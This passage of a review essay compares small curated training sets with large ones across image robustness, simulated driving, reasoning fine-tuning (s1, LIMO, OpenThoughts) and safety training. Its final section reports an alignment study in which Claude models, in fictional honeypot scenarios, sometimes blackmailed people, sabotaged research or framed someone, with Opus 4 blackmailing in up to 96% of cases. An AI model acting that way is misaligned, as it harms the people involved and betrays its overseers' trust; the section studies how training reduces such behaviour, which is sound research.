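The formula predicts 36% for the smallest dataset and 23% for the largest, a modest drop for 18,000 times as many images. Some of that drop may come from model size, since larger datasets tended to be used with larger models and the formula doesn't adjust for this. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points.

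The largest version of DINOv2, which trained on a curated collection, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models nearly matched it but trained on about 155 times as much data. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that curation matters more than volume. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate curation because DINOv2 and SigLIP also differ in their training methods. When the researchers compared CLIP models with the same architecture, the ones trained on more data were almost always more robust.

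They also tried augmentation, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet with geometric masks added to half of the training images. The model improved on masks with new shapes but not new colours. Six people recognised over 93% of pictures even under heavy masks, but they were tested only on colours the model had trained on, so the new colours may have been harder for people too. As with image corruptions, the benefit of augmentation depended on how closely it resembled the test.

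### Driving in unfamiliar conditions

Mallak and Maalouf conclude from their simulated driving tests that "targeted exposure" to difficult conditions can partly substitute for more training data. Their main evidence is that a model trained on one autumn drive succeeded in 51.5% of out-of-distribution tests, compared with 45.4% for a model trained on five spring drives.

Variety in what the drives show clearly matters, but the evidence about difficult conditions is weaker. The autumn drive took place on a dry day, which is not a difficult condition. Among models trained on five drives, the one trained in snow did slightly worse overall than the one trained on dry summer days, and the models were not all evaluated on the same OOD tests.

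Pretraining raised success far more than the 4.8 points gained from adding summer drives. The best model without pretraining reached 57.2% after 14 summer drives. Replacing its raw camera input with features from large pretrained image models raised success to between 84.0% and 88.5%, depending on the image model. The image models' training data probably included many pictures of cities, snow and night-time streets, conditions that were new to the driving model.

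Training on drives from more conditions also helped in some cases. With features from the pretrained model BLIP-2, adding night drives on rural roads to the daytime ones raised daytime success in the city from 60.6% to 70.1%, while success in the original conditions fell from 100% to 98.3%. This variety came from real recordings of another condition, not altered copies of the old drives.

### Implications for small augmented sets

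The CLIP studies support one premise of the case for edited data, that more examples of the same kind don't change a model's effective robustness. They don't show that a small augmented set can beat a large one. As data from one source is added, raw OOD accuracy usually keeps rising along the linear trend with in-distribution accuracy, but the strong form of the claim holds only if OOD accuracy levels off or falls.

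The targeted additions in these studies were also large. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions changed almost a quarter of the training set, and each rendition was a new picture with its own content. Altered photographs may be a poor substitute. To test this, researchers could redraw 13 million of the natural images in various artistic styles, train CLIP on those instead of the real renditions, and compare the two models on the rendition tests. If the redrawn photographs worked nearly as well, a change of style would be enough. Otherwise, much of the benefit must come from the subjects and compositions of real drawings.

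Large pretrained models also change what counts as a fair baseline. On some corruption tests, augmenting 48,000 small images helped more than adding any number of ordinary ones, but those classifiers were trained from scratch. A developer who can start from CLIP already has some of the variety that augmentation is supposed to add. Similarly, RoBERTa often gains less than BERT from edited text, though the results are inconsistent. Augmented data are most likely to help where the pretraining data were sparse, which is difficult to check when the model's developer hasn't released them.

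## Small curated sets for fine-tuning language models

When developers fine-tune a language model, each example is usually a prompt with a good response, and training makes similar responses more likely. By then the model has learned from trillions of words, so it may already be capable of the behaviour and only need to learn when to use it, which might take only a few examples. Min and colleagues suggested a similar explanation after 405 edited pairs taught BERT to use word order.

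*LIMA* (2023) was an early demonstration of fine-tuning a language model on a small curated set, which contained 1,000 prompts and responses. The model was the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). After fine-tuning, it gave competitive answers to a wide range of prompts, but it was less robust than commercial models, and an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak response. Writing the examples also took a lot of effort.

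Work from 2025 extended the idea to reasoning. Its best-known datasets were built by selection instead of augmentation. Selection chooses which examples the model sees without changing them. Rewriting, another option, keeps a prompt and replaces its response with a better one. The choice of control depends on the method, and for a selected set the natural control is a random sample of the same size from the same pool.

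### Choosing 1,000 examples from 59,000

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions, over half mathematics problems from one collection. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace (step-by-step working) and an answer for each. The researchers removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two smaller models could solve. They then drew 1,000 questions from different subjects, favouring those with long traces.

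They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on this set and on several alternatives. The table gives percent accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 problems from a school mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 competition problems), and GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions).

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
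| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 selected | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The comparison is unusually well controlled because every row has the same base model and the same teacher, the model whose answers the student learns to imitate. The selected set did about as well as a pool 59 times its size. But the AIME result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from the full pool scoring 13 points below the selected set to 20 points above it, and the selected set beat the random one by only four problems.

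Quantity also mattered, since going from 1,000 random examples to all 59,000 raised accuracy by about 17 points on AIME and 6 on GPQA Diamond. Training on a selected subset achieved most of that gain with far fewer examples.

Training on the selected set took 7 GPU hours, compared with 394 for the full pool. The saving applies only to training. The researchers used the length of the traces to choose examples, so they first had Gemini answer all 59,000 questions. Anyone repeating the procedure on a new subject would also have to generate the full pool before selecting from it.

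"Quality" here also has little to do with correct labels. The researchers chose examples mainly for difficulty and variety, and by their own grading, only 53.6% of the selected examples had correct solutions. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to reason.

None of the three tests is clearly out-of-distribution, because the pool included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021 and olympiad questions in several sciences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection helps, but weak evidence about how models perform on unfamiliar data.

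### LIMO and sets 100 times larger

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested OOD performance more directly. They began with tens of millions of mathematics problems and kept 817 that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. For each problem, they gathered solutions from people and from several models, then chose one with clear explanations and frequent checks of its steps.

They fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these 817 examples and, separately, on two much larger sets. Four of their seven OOD tests are sets of exam problems in Chinese, although the 817 examples contain no Chinese. Two others cover sciences besides mathematics. The table gives the average score for each group of tests.

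| Training data | Three in-domain tests | Seven OOD tests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.3 | 48.4 |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 | 70.4 | 53.0 |
| LIMO, 817 | 81.3 | 69.2 |

Ye and colleagues summarise this as a 40.5-point gain in OOD generalisation over models trained on 100 times more data. That figure is the lead over only the model trained on NuminaMath, averaged over all ten tests, including the three in-domain ones. Fine-tuning on NuminaMath made the model worse than no fine-tuning, so the lead is weak evidence about quantity. NuminaMath's solutions also lack the long, self-checking traces found in the 817 examples.

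LIMO's 16-point lead over OpenThoughts on the OOD tests, with a training set 140 times smaller, is better evidence for the strong form of the claim. But this baseline may be weaker than it should be. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) report that their own 32-billion-parameter model, trained on the same 114,000 examples, averaged 83.7% on the three in-domain tests, 13 points above Ye and colleagues' figure and slightly above LIMO. Differences in training or scoring could explain the gap. Guha and colleagues don't report results on the Chinese tests, so LIMO may still lead on those.

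Ye and colleagues' smaller experiments control more variables. They took 500 easy problems, 500 harder ones and 500 old AIME problems, and used DeepSeek-R1 to solve them all. The AIME problems gave the best results on AIME 2024, as expected, but also on MATH500, at 91.2%, even though the other two sets came from the same collection as that test. On MATH500, then, training on more difficult problems helped more than training on problems from the test's own source.

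Another experiment varied the quality of the solutions to a fixed set of 500 problems. The model trained on the best-explained solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH500 than the model trained on the worst. People wrote some of the solutions and models generated others, so the source of a solution may have varied along with its quality.

*LIMI* (2025) makes an even stronger claim about agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. A model fine-tuned on 78 examples scored about 57% on a group of generalisation tests, compared with 39% for one fine-tuned on 260 examples and 34% for one fine-tuned on 7,610. The set of 260 also beating the set of 7,610 suggests that the datasets differ in more than size and how carefully they were curated, and the tasks they contain may matter as much.

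### More data on smaller models

Guha and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about size. They ran over 1,000 experiments, typically with 31,600 examples each, to find the best way to build a reasoning dataset. They then scaled the dataset up to 1.2 million examples and used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller version of the model used in the s1 and LIMO experiments.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 8.0% to 53.3% and on GPQA Diamond from 24.6% to 53.7%. The same base model did worse when fine-tuned on LIMO or s1.1, a version of the s1 set with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on many tests was still rising at about a million examples, though it levelled off on MATH500.

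Guha and colleagues report that their recipe beat other datasets across the range of sizes they tried, starting from a few hundred examples. Their lead over LIMO therefore comes from both better examples and more of them.

The gains also did not extend to all unfamiliar material. The model's score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in many subjects, fell from 12.7% to 10.2% after training on 1.2 million examples. The training data covered only mathematics, code and science, and adding more of it did not improve the score on this broader test.

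Some of their results go against common ideas of quality:

- With the total fixed at 31,600, drawing coding questions from the two best sources gave an average of 41.3%, while drawing them from sixteen gave 36.4%. The extra sources were also the lower-ranked ones, so this experiment can't separate variety from the quality of each source.
- Discarding answers that looked wrong did not help, which fits the high share of incorrect solutions in the s1 set.
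- Having the teacher answer each question up to 16 times worked about as well as collecting more questions. Khashabi and colleagues found something similar when edited questions replaced new ones.

In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the training set with fewer other differences between the sets. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer questions from 13 broad fields, including law and medicine, and fine-tuned models on random samples of 1,000 to 500,000 of the resulting examples. Performance rose steadily with sample size for two base models from different developers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

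They also retrained Llama on the LIMO and s1 sets and report that their own data did better on general science tests. Both small sets are mostly mathematics, so some of the difference is probably because their own data was closer to the test material. To check this, they also trained on questions from their own pool that closely resembled those in LIMO and s1.

At a given size, selecting difficult questions and traces with varied reasoning strategies still worked better than random sampling. This is consistent with the s1 results, where selection and quantity each improved on 1,000 random examples. The disagreement is about how soon extra data stops being useful.

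Model size may explain some of it. Li and Guha and their colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a small model may have less knowledge for a few examples to bring out. Ye and colleagues make a similar argument. When they fine-tuned an older 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen1.5, on the same 817 examples, it reached only 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5, whose pretraining included better mathematical data. The older model may also be worse at mathematics in general. A stronger test would fine-tune it on a large set as well and compare the results.

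There are signs that more data helps larger models too. Muennighoff and colleagues list a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples. It scored 72.6% on AIME, while their best result with 1,000 examples was 56.7%. On MATH500, where both models scored above 90%, it led by only 1.3 points. The two models had different teachers, though, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's result.

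*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) concludes that dataset size still matters, but that adding examples stops helping on the hardest questions. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compares LIMO with OpenThoughts data on small models and finds that LIMO's advantage shrinks as the models become more capable. This counts against the theory that capable models benefit most from careful curation.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

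The gap between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 shows why both datasets should be compared using the same base model. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) also notes that the gain from fine-tuning on long reasoning traces varies a lot between base models.

The teacher, meaning the model that writes the training answers, can matter as much as the choice of examples. Guha and colleagues compared three versions of s1's 1,000 questions that differed only in which model had answered them. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 63.6% with answers from DeepSeek-R1, 59.6% with Gemini's and 51.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. For comparison, using all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 had changed accuracy by half a point. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, since QwQ-32B gave better training data than DeepSeek-R1 although it scored lower on several of the tests.

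The length of the traces can also differ between sets. When Guha and colleagues edited 12,000 examples to remove phrases such as "wait" and the self-checking that followed, the average trace shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and average accuracy fell from 51.4% to 26.3%, though the number of examples stayed the same. A difference in trace length may be why NuminaMath did so badly in Ye and colleagues' comparison. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has to learn from.

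Training time is harder to equalise. Under Guha and colleagues' settings, a set of 800 examples gets 13 passes in batches of 32, or 325 steps, while a set of 1.2 million gets five passes in batches of 512, or up to 11,700 steps. Training on the small set for that many steps in batches of 512 would repeat each example over 7,000 times. It would be easier to shorten the large set's run. In 325 steps with batches of 32, a model could see 800 examples 13 times each or 10,400 examples once each, and the difference in accuracy would show whether repetition or new examples helped more.

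Finally, both models must be scored the same way. Muennighoff and colleagues list 26.7% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before fine-tuning, while Ye and colleagues list 16.5% for the same model. Guha and colleagues found that changing only the program that extracts answers could raise a model's MATH500 score from 55.0% to 82.2%. Differences between training runs also add noise, especially on a test with 30 problems.

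| Comparison | Base models | Same teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected and all 59,000 (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-32B | Yes |
| LIMO and OpenThoughts-114k (Ye and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-32B | Partly |
| 1.2 million examples and LIMO or s1.1 (Guha and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | No |
| Random samples of 1,000 to 500,000 (Li and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Yes |

Only the last comparison, which favours more data, covers a second base model. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 of their examples, which raised its MATH500 score from 43.2% to 83.8%, but they report only that dataset size. Ye and colleagues' run with Qwen1.5 also leaves out the larger sets. *SCALE* (2025) fine-tuned four models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, on 800 problems from a similar collection, but it used newly generated traces, so it doesn't repeat the LIMO experiment.

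### Small sets in safety training

Developers can't train a model on every situation in which it might misbehave, so safety training has to carry over to unfamiliar ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to achieve this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios called honeypots, which offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

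The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts and kept only those in which the model behaved well. For another version, they told the model to think about ethics and openness while it wrote its responses, then removed that instruction before training. A third dataset, "difficult advice", has no honeypots. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

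| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Every response in the second and third rows avoids the unethical act, so the improvement must come from how the model explains its choice. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so set size probably doesn't explain the improvement.

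The last two rows are the closest parallel to the strong form of the claim. A small set matched one 28 times as large on a test that closely resembles the large set, which should favour the large set. Kaushik and colleagues' revised film reviews instead favoured the small edited set. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations, the model trained on difficult advice showed less misaligned behaviour overall than models trained on either size of honeypot set.

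Unfamiliar prompts were not enough to produce this result. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time. (The post's introduction gives the final rate as zero, but its later figures imply about 1%.)

Claude also revised the advice responses against the constitution, but it did not revise the honeypot responses in the same way, although they were generated with extra instructions. A source-matched control would revise 3 million tokens of honeypot responses this way, to show how much of the benefit comes from the advice format and how much from better responses. A stronger teacher is less of a concern here than in the reasoning studies, because Claude Sonnet 4 generated data for its own further training.

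The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of training, which was far greater for the larger honeypot set, and the researchers don't say in the post how many times they repeated each run. They report the comparison only for Claude Sonnet 4, though they used a smaller Claude model in other experiments, and they caution that other developers' models may respond differently.

Anthropic's released models are broadly consistent with the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, while Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. These models differ in many ways, so the experiments on Sonnet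 4 are better evidence about the effect of the training data.

Quantity still mattered when Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Blackmail became less common as the collection grew, up to about 350 million tokens. The smaller collections had a slightly different mix of documents, but the researchers doubt this had much effect.

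They also tried augmentation in the strict sense, taking existing exercises in which a user makes a harmful request and adding descriptions of tools the model never needed and more varied background instructions. The request itself stayed the same. Mixing these altered exercises with the originals improved the model's behaviour on honeypots somewhat faster during training. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result doesn't show which one helped.
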